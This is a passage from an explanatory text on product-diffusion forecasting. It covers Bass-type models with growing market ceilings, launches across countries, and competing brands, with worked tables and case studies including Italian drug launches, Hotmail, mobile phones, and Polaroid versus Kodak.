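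The version with the growth term can still include the effects of price and advertising on timing. Guseo and Schuster multiply the first part of the equation by x(t), the function that speeds up or slows down adoption in the generalised Bass model, and leave the growth term unchanged. They argue that an intervention can influence people who have not yet bought, whereas z(t) describes the past. A forecaster can use x(t) for the speed of adoption and m(t) for the size of the market in the same model.

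### The worked example with a growing ceiling

The table continues the worked example (p = 0.01, q = 0.4) and compares a ceiling fixed at one million with one that starts at one million and grows by 3% a year from launch. All figures are new adopters per year.

| Years since launch | Fixed ceiling | Growing ceiling, simple replacement | Growing ceiling, growth term included | Part due to the growth term |
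|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 57,000 | 62,000 | 71,000 | 5,000 |
| 9 | 105,000 | 136,000 | 157,000 | 19,000 |
| 12 | 74,000 | 130,000 | 138,000 | 33,000 |
| 15 | 30,000 | 91,000 | 91,000 | 43,000 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 61,000 | 62,000 | 54,000 |

With the growth term, sales peak at about 160,000 a year, 50% higher than with the fixed ceiling but only nine months later. The curve has much the same shape up to the peak. In year 5 the growing ceiling raises sales by a quarter, which a slightly higher q could also explain. The forecasts diverge after the peak. By year 20, sales have almost stopped under the fixed ceiling but are still 62,000 a year under the growing one, with about 87% of that coming from the growth term.

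Letting the ceiling grow therefore matters most after the peak, for example to a firm deciding whether to close a production line. How the ceiling enters the equation matters less for annual sales at that stage, since the two forecasts with a growing ceiling are nearly identical from year 15. They differ most around the peak, when the growth term adds about 15% to sales.

The two versions also imply different numbers of owners. With simple replacement, penetration levels off near 93% because newcomers without the product keep arriving, while with the growth term it approaches 100%. By year 20, the pool contains 1.82 million people, of whom 1.66 million have adopted under simple replacement and 1.80 million with the growth term. A survey of ownership late in the product's life could distinguish the two versions when annual sales could not.

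If the ceiling suddenly stopped growing in year 15, forecast sales would drop immediately from 91,000 a year to 48,000 with the growth term. With simple replacement, they would decline gradually from the same level, because people already in the pool would still be deciding. A forecaster who expects the ceiling to stop growing at a known date, such as the end of a programme that connects villages to the electricity grid, should therefore think carefully before including the growth term.

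### Why an exponential ceiling cannot last

An exponential ceiling grows without limit, but the number of possible buyers is finite. The worked example assumed a country of four million households. At 3% a year, the ceiling passes two million in year 23 and exceeds the number of households in year 46. At 20% a year, which is possible for a new product that is rapidly getting cheaper, it would pass four million in year 7.

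The sales forecast fails in a similar way. With the growth term, annual sales in the worked example fall until about year 21 and then rise by about 3% a year forever. First-time purchases can't keep growing at that rate unless the population does too. *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* calls the exponential form unrealistic in the long run for this reason, although that form gave the study's best short-term forecasts of smartphone use.

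A ceiling that levels off would solve this problem, but the forecaster then has to estimate the final level. Well before its midpoint, a logistic ceiling grows almost exponentially, so early sales fit a final level of three million nearly as well as one of thirty million. Estimating a constant m from early data presents the same difficulty. An exponential ceiling is reasonable for forecasts a few years ahead, and capping it at an outside limit, such as the number of households, at least keeps it from exceeding the population.

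### A drug launch with a slowdown

Sales of many new products rise, pause or dip, and then rise again. The usual explanation is that there are two kinds of buyer, enthusiasts who buy first and a main market that takes longer to persuade. Guseo and Guidolin's working paper *Market potential dynamics in innovation diffusion* (2009) offers an explanation with only one kind. Because z(t) = m(t)w(t), yearly sales are the sum of m(t)w′(t), which comes from adoption within the existing pool, and m′(t)w(t), which comes from growth of the pool. If awareness spreads much earlier or much later than adoption, the two parts peak at different times, and their sum can have a slowdown or two peaks. For other parameter values, it has a single peak, as in the Bass model.

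The model was fitted to weekly sales of five drugs in Italy, one of them in two regions, from 2005 to 2007. One was a barnidipine-based treatment for high blood pressure that went on sale in April 2005. For north-eastern Italy, the estimate of K was about 647,000 packages, and the weekly coefficients were p_c = 0.0038 and q_c = 0.081 for awareness and p = 0.0010 and q = 0.0185 for adoption. The table shows the weekly sales implied by these estimates.

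| Week | Packages sold per week | Part due to the growth term |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 650 | 270 |
| 40 | 1,480 | 530 |
| 60 | 1,900 | 320 |
| 80 | 2,250 | 110 |
| 100 | 2,690 | 30 |

Sales rise by 830 between weeks 20 and 40, by 420 in the next twenty weeks and by 350 in the twenty after that, before growth picks up again. By week 60, the ceiling has reached 94% of K, so few newcomers are left to add to sales. Word of mouth among buyers is still weak then and doesn't make up for the shortage of newcomers until about week 80. Guseo and Guidolin describe the slowdown for this drug as weak but visible.

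*Modelling a dynamic market potential as function of knowledge in innovation diffusion* fits the Bass model to the same series and estimates a ceiling of 305,000 packages, less than half of K. The 95% confidence interval for the Bass ceiling, 290,000 to 321,000, does not overlap the one for K, 534,000 to 760,000. The Guseo-Guidolin model also fits much better. It explains 99.99% of the variance, compared with 99.86% for the Bass model, and removes about 96% of the squared error that the Bass model leaves.

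The better fit calls for some caution because the data are cumulative sales, which any S-shaped curve follows closely. The errors are also strongly correlated from week to week (the Durbin-Watson statistic is 0.26, and it is close to 2 when errors are independent), so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about K.

The Bass model's estimates put the sales peak at about 2,700 packages a week in week 97, before the data end. The Guseo-Guidolin model's estimates put it at about 3,300 a week around week 149, seven months after the data end. A manufacturer would plan to cut production under the first forecast and expand it under the second. Sales up to July 2007 cannot show which forecast was right, but later sales could have done so within a year.

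In the estimates for two of the drugs, adoption came before awareness, the reverse of the usual order. One was pregabalin, a treatment for nerve pain. Its adoption curve peaked in week 8 and its awareness curve in week 75. Under these estimates, sales reach about 50,000 packages a week around week 22, dip slightly, and peak again at about 56,000 around week 60. Guseo and Guidolin suggest that patients in severe pain had been waiting for the drug, so demand had built up before launch.

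This may be right, but the model infers awareness from sales alone, which makes it easy to use but hard to check. The European Commission approved pregabalin for anxiety disorder in 2006, during the period the data cover, and a new approved use would enlarge the market just as news of the product would. The awareness curve can be distinguished from the adoption curve only because of the square root. Without it, sales would be K multiplied by two Bass curves, and swapping the curves would change nothing.

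Guseo and Guidolin accept that slowdowns can have several causes, including outside shocks. They object to the theory of two kinds of buyer because they see no reason to assume two groups rather than three or four. Their evidence shows that their model can reproduce a slowdown, but not how often awareness is the cause, because they chose series that contained a slowdown.

Petropoulos and colleagues report that the model forecasts significantly better than the Bass model, mainly because it describes the early part of a series better. Guidolin (2014), in *A Diffusion Model with Dynamic Potential*, also reports better forecasts for products in energy, entertainment and pharmaceuticals. These results are encouraging, but Guidolin, one of the model's inventors, wrote both the 2014 paper and that part of the review by Petropoulos and colleagues.

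The choice of ceiling can matter a great deal when the data cover a short period, as with the email service Hotmail. *Modelling a dynamic market potential as function of knowledge in innovation diffusion* fits the Bass and Guseo-Guidolin models to weekly registrations from Hotmail's first year, 1996 to 1997. The Bass model explains 99.96% of the variance and gives a ceiling of 6.7 million subscribers, which Hotmail soon passed. The Guseo-Guidolin model explains 99.98% and gives an ultimate ceiling of 69 million, with a confidence interval from 44 to 95 million. The larger figure was closer to what happened, but the confidence intervals for both adoption coefficients include zero, so it is hard to separate adoption from awareness with these data. The chapter presents the analysis as an after-the-fact explanation with no predictive value.

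## Globalisation and the spread to new countries

A ceiling that depends only on time does not explain why the market grows. For a product sold worldwide, the obvious explanation is globalisation, because the number of possible adopters rises as companies enter new countries. This explanation combines three effects that should be treated separately. Launching in a new country turns some of its residents into potential adopters, which raises the current worldwide ceiling. Adopters in one country can persuade people in another, which speeds up adoption there but does not raise the ceiling. Rising incomes raise a country's own ceiling, as explained in an earlier section.

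A new technology can take decades to launch in every country. Japan introduced a cellular telephone network in 1979 and France in 1985. Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary (1996) report in *Globalization* that only 63 of 184 countries and territories had one by September 1990. They call the spread of launches from country to country the breadth of adoption, and the growth within each country its depth. A curve of worldwide subscriptions combines breadth and depth.

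### Three regions with fixed ceilings

Suppose a product launches in region A in year 0, in region B in year 5 and in region C in year 10. Each region has the worked example's ceiling of one million and the same p and q, and adoption in one region does not affect adoption in the others. The table shows new adopters per year at each date, measured just after any launch on that date.

| Year | World's current ceiling | Region A | Region B | Region C | World total | One equation for the world |
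|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10,000 | – | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 2 million | 57,000 | 10,000 | – | 67,000 | 71,000 |
| 10 | 3 million | 101,000 | 57,000 | 10,000 | 168,000 | 267,000 |
| 15 | 3 million | 30,000 | 101,000 | 57,000 | 188,000 | 221,000 |
| 20 | 3 million | 4,500 | 30,000 | 101,000 | 136,000 | 44,000 |
| 25 | 3 million | 600 | 4,500 | 30,000 | 36,000 | 6,000 |

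The world total peaks at about 190,000 a year in year 14, five years after the peak in region A. The ceiling in each region stays at one million throughout, while the world's current ceiling triples. Seen alone, the world total would look like that of a single market with a rising ceiling.

The last column shows a forecast based on that impression. It uses a single Bass equation for the whole world, with the same p and q and with m simply replaced by the ceiling in the second column. The ceiling is exactly right at every date, but the forecast peaks at 315,000 in year 12, two thirds too high. The error comes from word of mouth. When region C opens, world penetration in the equation is 29%, and the equation applies that figure to region C, where nobody owns the product yet. With the growth term, the error is larger. Penetration is then 59% when region C opens, so about 590,000 people there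 would buy on launch day.

A forecaster could instead estimate every parameter from the world total. With the ceiling fixed at three million from the start, p = 0.0077 and q = 0.238 give a peak of the right size in the right year. The fit is worse elsewhere (115,000 in year 20 instead of 136,000), and q is 40% below its value in every region because delays between launches look like slow word of mouth in the world total. A constant ceiling can therefore describe a completed world curve fairly well even when the launches were years apart, but its p and q would be misleading if used to forecast a launch in a single country.

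### Adding up the countries

The alternative to a moving world ceiling is to give each country its own Bass curve, starting at its own launch date, and add the curves up:

N(t) = m₁F(t − τ₁) + m₂F(t − τ₂) + m₃F(t − τ₃) + …

Here m₁ is the ceiling in country 1, τ₁ is the launch date there, and F is the Bass curve for penetration, which is zero before launch. With the three regions above, this formula reproduces the world total exactly. If the regions share p and q, the forecaster must estimate five parameters, the same number as in the Guseo-Guidolin model.

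The formula also needs the launch dates, including future ones. A forecaster in year 9 who left out region C would predict sales of 35,000 in year 20 instead of 136,000. A company forecasting its own product can take the dates from its launch plan. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, describe a game-theoretic model for choosing when to launch in each country. In this model, a company does better to enter countries one after another when foreign markets grow slowly, competitive pressure is low, entry is expensive and early adopters abroad strongly help later launches.

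A whole category's launch dates depend on many sellers and often on governments, which decided, for example, when cellular service could start. In *Globalization*, Dekimpe and colleagues estimated the chance that a country without a cellular network would launch one in a given year. They grouped countries by economic similarity, using a World Bank classification. The chance was 43% higher if a quarter of the countries in the same group already had a network than if none did, and 105% higher if half did. Richer countries tended to launch earlier and communist countries later. The estimates also implied that all 156 countries in this part of the analysis would launch eventually. Launches in similar countries can therefore raise the world's current ceiling sooner without changing its final level.

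### Influence across borders

After launch, adopters abroad may also affect how fast people buy. Peres and colleagues write a general model in which each country has its own Bass equation with an extra term:

dFᵢ/dt = (pᵢ + qᵢFᵢ + ΣδᵢⱼFⱼ)(1 − Fᵢ)

Fᵢ is penetration in country i, and the sum runs over all the other countries. The coefficient δᵢⱼ measures how strongly penetration in country j affects people in country i.

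If people in region C respond to adopters in region A with δ = 0.05, and region A has reached 59% penetration when region C launches, the rate of adoption in region C starts at 4% a year instead of 1%. Sales start at about 40,000 a year instead of 10,000. Sales peak about five years after launch instead of nine. The ceiling in region C is still one million, so all the extra early sales would otherwise have happened later.

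This influence could come from conversations between people in different countries, or from people seeing that a product has succeeded abroad and concluding that it is safe to buy. The equation cannot separate the two effects, because δ includes both.

Peres and colleagues report that most studies find faster diffusion in countries that launch later. Influence from abroad would produce this pattern, but so would improvements in the product. Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary (1999), in *Multi-Market and Global Diffusion*, point out that countries that start later typically get a better version, which may be a major reason they adopt it faster. However, Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary (1996), in *Comparing Adoption Patterns*, found that previous launches elsewhere had no effect on either first-year penetration or later growth in mobile telephony. Desiraju, Nair and Chintagunta (2004), in *Diffusion of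 New Pharmaceutical Drugs in Developing and Developed Nations*, found that later launches were associated with faster diffusion in developed countries but not in developing ones.

In *Mixing Behavior in Cross-Country Diffusion*, Putsis, Balasubramanian and colleagues (1997) tried to measure the influence between countries directly. They used sales of video recorders, microwave ovens, CD players and home computers in ten European countries to estimate how far people's contacts crossed borders. Germany, France, Italy and Spain generally had the highest rates of contact, so they recommended launching there first to help later launches in countries such as Denmark and Austria.

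Estimates of cross-country influence are fragile. In *A New Multivariate Product Growth Model*, Boswijk, Fok and Franses (2006) simulated sales in two countries using models with cross-country influence, then fitted a separate Bass curve to each country without it. The separate curves reproduced the sales almost perfectly. Adoption in both countries follows an S-shape, so the foreign series adds little information to the domestic one.

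The forecasting evidence is more favourable. Hartman, Mallick and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Cross-Country Influence Dynamics in New Product Diffusions*, studied seven consumer products in 31 countries and forecast sales in years 8 to 10 after launch, one to three years past the end of their data. The best of their 16 models combined word of mouth from abroad with the example set by richer countries, and weighted each by the trade or tourism between countries. Its mean squared forecast error was 69% lower than the Bass model's, which makes the typical error about 45% smaller. Improvements across the 16 models ranged from 3% to 69%, with a median of about 47%. The researchers ranked the models on the same forecast years, so the best one would probably reduce the error less on new products. But all 16 beat the Bass model, which suggests that foreign data help even when the estimate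 of δ is unreliable.

### Pooling short national series

Fitting a separate curve for each country requires data from that country, and a new product has only a few years of it. In *Comparing Adoption Patterns*, Dekimpe and colleagues first fitted a separate Bass model to mobile phone subscriptions in each of 57 countries, using data from 1979 to 1992. Almost 95% of the fits gave estimates that were statistically insignificant or had impossible values. The estimated ceiling on subscribers was negative in twelve countries. It was 217 million in Morocco, which had fewer than 30 million people, and only 14 million in the United States.

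When some countries have only short data series, researchers pool the data, estimating one model on many countries together so that the long series help determine the parameters for countries with short ones. Gatignon, Eliashberg and Robertson (1989) developed an early method in *Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns*, making p and q depend on national characteristics such as how cosmopolitan a country is. Once forecasters have estimated those relationships, they can use a new country's characteristics to estimate its p and q before anyone there has bought the product.

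Dekimpe and colleagues went further and took the ceiling out of the estimation altogether. Their equation for country i is

nᵢ(t) = [Aᵢ + BᵢNᵢ(t − 1)/mᵢ][mᵢ − Nᵢ(t − 1)], where mᵢ = CᵢSᵢ

S is the population and C is the share of it that could ever adopt. For mobile phones, they defined C as the share of people who were literate, lived in urban areas and had enough income for basic telephone service. They then proceeded in three steps:

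1. Set the ceiling, mᵢ, from population and social statistics.
2. Calculate A as first-year adopters divided by the ceiling.
3. Estimate the growth rate, B, which is the only parameter left.

For countries with too little history, the researchers predicted A and B from characteristics such as the death rate (a proxy for poverty) and the number of ethnic groups. This method gave plausible values for all 184 countries. They also report that mobile phone manufacturers used versions of the model successfully for eight years, but the forecasts are confidential and unpublished.

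Estimating national ceilings from pooled sales is riskier. *Pooling Multi-country Data*, by Islam and Meade, used an average of five or six observations per country for digital mobile phones, ISDN lines (an early digital telephone service) and fax machines. In one version of the model, each country had its own ceiling and all countries shared a growth rate. In another, the ceiling depended on national income, charges and the size of the market at launch. The first version put Italy's ceiling at 0.5 digital mobile subscribers per 100 people, although nearly 30 people per 100 had a mobile phone by 1998. The second put the ceiling at 84.

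For digital mobile phones, the version with income and charges gave better forecasts up to three years ahead. At four years, the version with separate ceilings did better because it did not need forecasts of income and charges. A model with a badly wrong ceiling can therefore still forecast competitively for a few years, while sales are far from levelling off.

### How much countries differ

*Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries* (Talukdar, Sudhir and Ainslie, 2002) is one of the broadest studies of national ceilings, covering six products in 31 countries with 60% of the world's population, including China, India and Brazil. The average ceiling was 52% in developed countries and 17% in developing ones. Sales took 19.25 years to peak in developing countries, about 18% longer than the 16.33 years in developed ones, even though developing countries often benefited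 from a later launch. *Diffusion of New Pharmaceutical Drugs in Developing and Developed Nations* also reports lower ceilings and slower diffusion in developing countries for new medicines.

A gap that wide makes a single world ceiling hard to interpret. At these averages, a launch in a rich country of 100 million people adds about 52 million potential adopters, compared with 17 million in a poor country of the same size. If rich countries launch first, as they did with mobile phones, the world's current ceiling will rise quickly at first and then more slowly, even if launches continue at a steady pace.

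Talukdar and colleagues pooled their data with a hierarchical Bayes method, which estimates each country's parameters separately but pulls uncertain ones towards values typical of that country and product. This substantially improved forecasts, especially in the first years after a launch. They also found that the past performance of other products in a country is more useful for estimating the ceiling m there, while the same product's performance in other countries is more useful for estimating p and q. A forecaster of a new kitchen appliance's sales in Brazil would therefore base m on earlier appliances in Brazil, and p and q on the new appliance's sales elsewhere.

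Country ceilings are much less certain than these averages suggest. Hartman and colleagues define each ceiling as a share of the current population, so it rises as the population grows. Their plain Bass model gave an average share of 16%. Adding influence from abroad raised the average to between 81% and 89% with the same data. Slow early growth can mean either a small market or a large one where growth depends on influence from abroad, and seven years of sales data are not enough to tell which.

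The choice of ceiling also affects which countries appear closest to saturation. When Dekimpe and colleagues divided mobile phone subscriptions by total population, the Scandinavian countries ranked first. Thailand ranked ahead of them when the subscriptions were divided by the number of literate city dwellers who could afford a telephone.

### One world curve or many national ones

A world curve needs only one series of sales, which is often all that a forecaster can get. It also smooths out national disruptions such as a delayed licence or a recession. It may well be good enough for forecasting next year's sales of a product already on sale in most countries. However, it can't show whether a rise in the world's ceiling comes from new launches, larger ceilings in existing markets, or both. This matters for longer forecasts because launches stop adding to the ceiling once the product has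 reached every country.

In the three-region example, the last launch takes place in year 10, but sales keep rising until year 14. Sales growth in those four years is not evidence that the ceiling will rise further. A forecaster who had seen the ceiling rise by a million every five years and expected this to continue would forecast a ceiling of five million in year 20, when it is still three million. A list of the countries yet to launch, with a rough ceiling for each, would prevent this mistake with little effort.

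National models are therefore better while important launches are still ahead, or when a firm must decide where to build capacity. They need launch dates, an outside estimate of each ceiling and a pooling method, and poor choices of these can do more harm than the extra detail does good. In 1999, Dekimpe and colleagues knew of no systematic test of whether adding national characteristics to Bass-type models improves long-run forecasts. Work by Talukdar's and Hartman's teams has since shown gains from pooling and from modelling cross-country influence, but neither team compared its national forecasts with a single world curve. A practical compromise is to group countries into a few regions by launch date and income, as in the example, and borrow p and q for the late starters.

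The world's ceiling can keep rising after a technology has launched in every country, because national ceilings can rise, as they did for mobile phones. Dekimpe and colleagues used literacy, urban living and income to set ceilings that averaged about three million subscribers per country, or roughly 550 million across all 184 countries. China's was just over five million, less than 1% of its population. Dekimpe and colleagues held the ceilings constant because their data covered a short period, and advised anyone forecasting over decades to project literacy, income and urbanisation as well. Peres and colleagues report that 4 billion people were using mobile phones by the end of 2008. Even if many of those were second subscriptions, the total was several times the sum of the ceilings. A forecast that added up fixed national ceilings would therefore have missed most of the eventual market,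 even with every launch included.

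## Competing brands

A national ceiling can also rise because more companies start selling the product. A new seller advertises, puts the product in more shops and often charges less than the first seller, so people who had ignored the category may start to consider it. But the new seller may instead win only customers whom the first seller would have won a year or two later, which divides the market without enlarging it. A company that supplies parts to every brand needs to forecast only the category total, while the first seller also needs to forecast its own share.

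### Two brands under one ceiling

The most common models assume that all brands compete for the same people. Let N₁ and N₂ be the adopters of two brands, and N their sum. The general model that Peres and colleagues give for competing brands is, for two of them,

dN₁/dt = (p₁ + q₁N₁/m + δ₁₂N₂/m)(m − N)

dN₂/dt = (p₂ + q₂N₂/m + δ₂₁N₁/m)(m − N)

Both equations end with m − N, the number of people who have bought neither brand, so each sale of one brand leaves fewer potential customers for the other. The coefficient q₁ measures how strongly owners of brand 1 bring in new buyers of brand 1, and δ₁₂ measures how strongly owners of brand 2 bring in new buyers of brand 1. For example, a neighbour who praises one make of dishwasher may persuade someone to buy that make, or just to buy a dishwasher of any make.

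Researchers have made different assumptions about whether a brand's owners influence buyers of other brands. Kim, Bridges and Srivastava (1999), in *A Simultaneous Model for Innovative Product Category Sales Diffusion and Competitive Dynamics*, treat owners of all brands as equally persuasive, so δ₁₂ = q₁ and δ₂₁ = q₂. Adding the two equations gives the ordinary Bass equation for the category, with p = p₁ + p₂ and q = q₁ + q₂. Mahajan, Sharma and Buzzell (1993) assume that owners influence only buyers of their own brand. Two later studies, one of consumer goods and one of mobile phone services, estimated influence within and across brands and found evidence of both.

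If all owners are equally persuasive, the split between the brands has a simple formula. Dividing the equation for brand 1 by the equation for the category cancels m − N and leaves dN₁/dN = (p₁ + qF₁)/(p + qF), where F = N/m and qF₁ stands for q₁F. Integrating gives

N₁ = m[(q₁/q)F + ((p₁q − q₁p)/q²) ln(1 + qF/p)]

Suppose brand 1 in the worked example (p = 0.01, q = 0.4) has 80% of the outside influence but half of the word of mouth. It wins 80% of the first buyers. Its share of cumulative sales falls to 62% by the time 10% of potential adopters have bought, and ends at 53%. An advertising lead at launch therefore mostly disappears unless it also produces a lead in word of mouth.

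Guseo and Mortarino let within-brand and cross-brand influence differ, on the condition that q₁ + δ₂₁ = q₂ + δ₁₂, so an owner of either brand has the same total effect on the category. The category then still follows a Bass curve, and each brand's sales have a closed-form solution. Because the market potential m(t) changes over time, each brand's equation also has a growth term, N₁m′(t)/m(t) for brand 1 and N₂m′(t)/m(t) for brand 2. These terms divide newcomers who adopt immediately between the brands in proportion to past sales, which favours the brand that is ahead.

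These equations become hard to use when several brands enter at different times. Each entry changes the behaviour of the existing brands, so the forecaster needs a new set of coefficients from that date. Guseo and Mortarino warn that with more than three brands, there are too many coefficients to estimate reliably unless a long stretch of data separates the entries.

The equations also ignore customers who switch brands. Peres and colleagues report that American mobile phone companies lost an average of 26.2% of their customers in 2005. Switching doesn't change the total number of customers in the category, but it can make the market for a brand that gains from it appear to be growing. In *When to Adopt a Service Innovation*, Paç, Savin and Velu add switching and possible market expansion to a Bass-type model in which an entrant faces two established firms.

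### A ceiling for each brand

Other models give each brand its own ceiling:

dN₁/dt = (p₁ + q₁N₁/m₁ + δ₁₂N₂/m₂)(m₁ − N₁)

Brand 2 has the matching equation. The last bracket now contains only brand 1's adopters, so a sale by brand 2 does not reduce the number of potential buyers left for brand 1. Brand 2 can still affect brand 1 through δ₁₂, which may be negative. Peres and colleagues give the example of Porsche's entry into sport utility vehicles, whose existing owners, stereotypically suburban mothers, put off the men Porsche was trying to reach.

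Separate ceilings suit products that appeal to different people. Guseo and Mortarino recommend another family of equations for such cases, the Lotka-Volterra models, which have no closed-form solution. If the two groups of customers overlap, however, adding their ceilings, m₁ and m₂, counts some people twice and overstates the category ceiling.

Some models assume an answer to whether a new brand enlarges the market. If all brands share a constant ceiling, a new brand can only divide the market or make people buy sooner. If each brand has its own ceiling, the category ceiling automatically rises by m₂, the second brand's ceiling, when that brand enters. Testing whether the market grew requires a model that allows either outcome, such as one with a shared ceiling that can change on the date of entry.

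### How much the first seller loses

Suppose a rival enters the worked example's market in year 5, when 142,000 people own the product, and wins half of all new adopters from then on. The table shows new adopters per year in two cases. In the first, the rival only divides the existing market, and in the second, it also raises the market potential by 40%, to 1.4 million. The year 5 row shows sales just after the rival enters.

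| Year | Category, no rival | First seller, rival only divides | Category, ceiling up 40% | First seller, ceiling up 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57,000 | 29,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| 9 | 105,000 | 53,000 | 143,000 | 72,000 |
| 12 | 74,000 | 37,000 | 121,000 | 60,000 |
| 15 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 56,000 | 28,000 |

Without a rival, the first seller eventually has a million customers. It ends with 571,000 if the rival only divides the market and 771,000 if the rival also enlarges it, so an entrant can enlarge a market considerably and still leave the first seller worse off. If the rival takes half of future adopters, the ceiling would need to rise to 1.86 million for the first seller to still reach a million customers. In general, if a rival takes a share s of future adopters, the first seller ends with as many customers as it would have had alone when the new ceiling is N + (m − N)/(1 −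 s), where N is the number of adopters when the rival enters and m is the original ceiling.

The first seller will not know for some time which case it is in. Immediately after entry, category sales are only 11% higher with the larger ceiling, because a higher ceiling also weakens word of mouth. A successful advertising campaign could produce the same increase. By year 9 the gap is 36%.

### Minivans, mobile phones and instant cameras

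In *Impact of a Late Entrant on the Diffusion of a New Product/Service* (2000), Trichy Krishnan, Frank Bass and V. Kumar studied actual brand entries, using data on minivans and on mobile phones in several American states. According to Peres and colleagues, an additional brand raised both the ceiling and q in some markets, and only one of them in others.

The result supports market expansion in some markets. Where only q rose, the entrant made people buy sooner without adding to the number who would eventually buy, and a firm that had built extra capacity for new customers would have regretted it. The variation also makes the finding hard to use, because a forecaster would need to know before the next entry what distinguishes the markets where the ceiling rose. Peres and colleagues note that none of the studies they review explains why competition accelerates growth.

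Mahajan, Sharma and Buzzell studied Kodak's 1976 entry into the American instant photography market, where Polaroid had been the only seller. Polaroid sued Kodak for patent infringement. The researchers split the people who had not yet bought into separate pools according to which brands could reach them. According to Peres and colleagues, Kodak took about 30% of its customers from Polaroid's potential buyers, but about two thirds of Polaroid's sales would not have happened without Kodak's entry.

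Kodak sold roughly 16 million instant cameras in ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Polaroid Seeks $5.7 Billion in Damages in Kodak Suit*. If the 30% applied to every Kodak sale, Polaroid lost about 4.8 million sales. The estimate of two thirds implies that Polaroid gained many more sales than that because of Kodak, and so benefited overall.

The two-thirds estimate depends on how many cameras Polaroid would have sold alone, which nobody observed. Polaroid was already growing fast. *A Fight for Survival*, a chapter in a history of the patent case, reports that sales of film for Polaroid's SX-70 camera rose 40% in 1975, the year before Kodak arrived, and that Polaroid's profits rose 166%. A model that underestimates how far that growth would have gone attributes the difference to Kodak. Early data on a growing market tend to produce this underestimate.

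In 1990 the judge in the case found that Polaroid had lost nearly $250 million in profits because of Kodak (*Polaroid Wins $909 Million From Kodak*, Los Angeles Times, 1990). This does not strictly contradict the model's result, since a firm can sell more cameras because of a rival and still earn less if the rival forces prices down. But it is a reason not to rely on the two thirds without other evidence.

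Kodak's entry did not keep the market large either. *The Hammer Falls Harder*, a later chapter of the same history, puts Polaroid and Kodak's combined sales at a peak of 8.2 million cameras in 1978 and at 3.1 million in 1984, when both firms were still selling instant cameras. Meanwhile, one-hour photo laboratories and cheaper 35-millimetre cameras were drawing customers away. A Bass curve also predicts a fall after the peak, so the decline alone is weak evidence about the market's ceiling.

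### Counting the sellers

Kim and colleagues made the ceiling depend directly on the number of firms selling the product, C(t):

m(t) = M(1 − e^(−kC(t)))

M is the long-run ceiling, and k measures how quickly the current ceiling approaches M as firms enter. The model also multiplies the coefficient of innovation by C(t), the number of firms, so that more firms mean more outside influence. For personal computers, it sets M at 45 million. If k were 0.05, the current ceiling would be 17.7 million with ten firms, 28.4 million with twenty and 38.9 million with forty, with each extra firm adding less than the one before.

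Two further equations predict the number of firms. Both the number entering and the number leaving depend on how many firms are already in the market, but entry also depends on current sales and exit on the change in sales. Kim and colleagues estimated all three equations together for video recorders, personal computers and workstations (powerful computers for engineers and scientists). Their data series were too short to estimate k and M separately, so they fixed M beforehand, using interviews with product managers, a fitted Bass model, counts of target customers and estimates in the trade press.

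Kim and colleagues estimated a positive and statistically significant k in all three markets, and took this as strong support for the idea that competition enlarges a market. This test is weaker than it seems, because any product with sales should have a positive k. If k were zero, the ceiling would be zero and nobody could buy the product. In this formula, a constant ceiling corresponds to a very large k, because the first firm alone would then bring m(t) up to M. It would be more informative to compare the estimates with a very large k than with zero.

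The formula also lowers the ceiling when firms leave, which is odd. If a shakeout (a sharp fall in the number of firms after a peak) reduced forty computer makers to twenty, the ceiling in the example would drop from 38.9 to 28.4 million. Yet buyers would still know what a computer is, and the surviving firms might be selling better machines at lower prices. The video recorder data already include a shakeout. A forecaster could keep the ceiling from falling by basing it on the largest number of firms so far.

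The effect on outside influence was significant only for personal computers. Kim and colleagues regard the number of firms as a stand-in for advertising, distribution and price cuts, which tend to increase together. Prices support this interpretation because they correlated more strongly with the number of firms (0.63 for video recorders, 0.91 for personal computers and 0.80 for workstations) than with cumulative sales (0.57, 0.20 and 0.34). The printed correlations are positive, which would mean that prices rose as firms entered. The argument requires prices to fall, so the figures presumably show only the strength of the relationship.

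If the number of firms is a proxy for price, a forecaster who has price data may not need the firm count. The number of firms is easier to obtain than advertising budgets and may capture several influences at once. But it gives a small assembler the same weight as IBM, and so few firms entered or left the workstation market each year that small changes in those numbers could shift the predicted pattern.

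### Two antidiabetic drugs in Italy

Guseo and Mortarino studied two brands that share the awareness-driven Guseo-Guidolin ceiling described earlier. Amaryl, from the multinational Sanofi-Aventis, and Solosa, from the Italian company Guidotti, are 2 mg tablets for type 2 diabetes. Both contain glimepiride, which was new to Italy when they went on sale in January 1999. Doctors can prescribe either one for the same patients, so a shared ceiling is reasonable. Twelve generic versions, which appeared from 2006 but never threatened the two original brands, are not included in the model.

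The data are monthly sales up to August 2014, 188 months for each drug. The model has eight parameters. Three of them (K, p_c and q_c) describe the ceiling, and the other five describe adoption and influence within and between the brands. Guseo and Mortarino fitted both series of cumulative sales together by nonlinear least squares and estimated K, the ultimate ceiling, at 48.7 million packages. The table shows the path their estimates imply for the two drugs together.

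| Month | Current ceiling (packages) | Packages sold per month | Part due to the growth term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.4 million | 42,000 | 15,000 |
| 60 | 32.7 million | 239,000 | 93,000 |
| 120 | 47.1 million | 275,000 | 35,000 |
| 180 | 48.6 million | 166,000 | 3,000 |

By these estimates, awareness took about ten years to spread almost completely. Guseo and Mortarino suggest that doctors were cautious about a new compound until they knew its side effects. Price probably doesn't explain the rising market potential, because the Italian health service negotiates and pays the price, which therefore has little influence on what doctors prescribe.

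Guseo and Mortarino compared this model with one that was identical except for a constant ceiling. The squared correlation between predicted and recorded monthly sales was 0.967 with the moving ceiling and 0.878 with the constant one, so the moving ceiling left about a quarter as much variation unexplained. The constant version also predicted far too few sales in the later months, and they judged its forecasts "totally unreliable". A statistical test of the improvement gave a value of 5,475. The usual threshold is about 4, but the value exaggerates the strength of the evidence because the test assumes independent errors, which cumulative sales rarely have.

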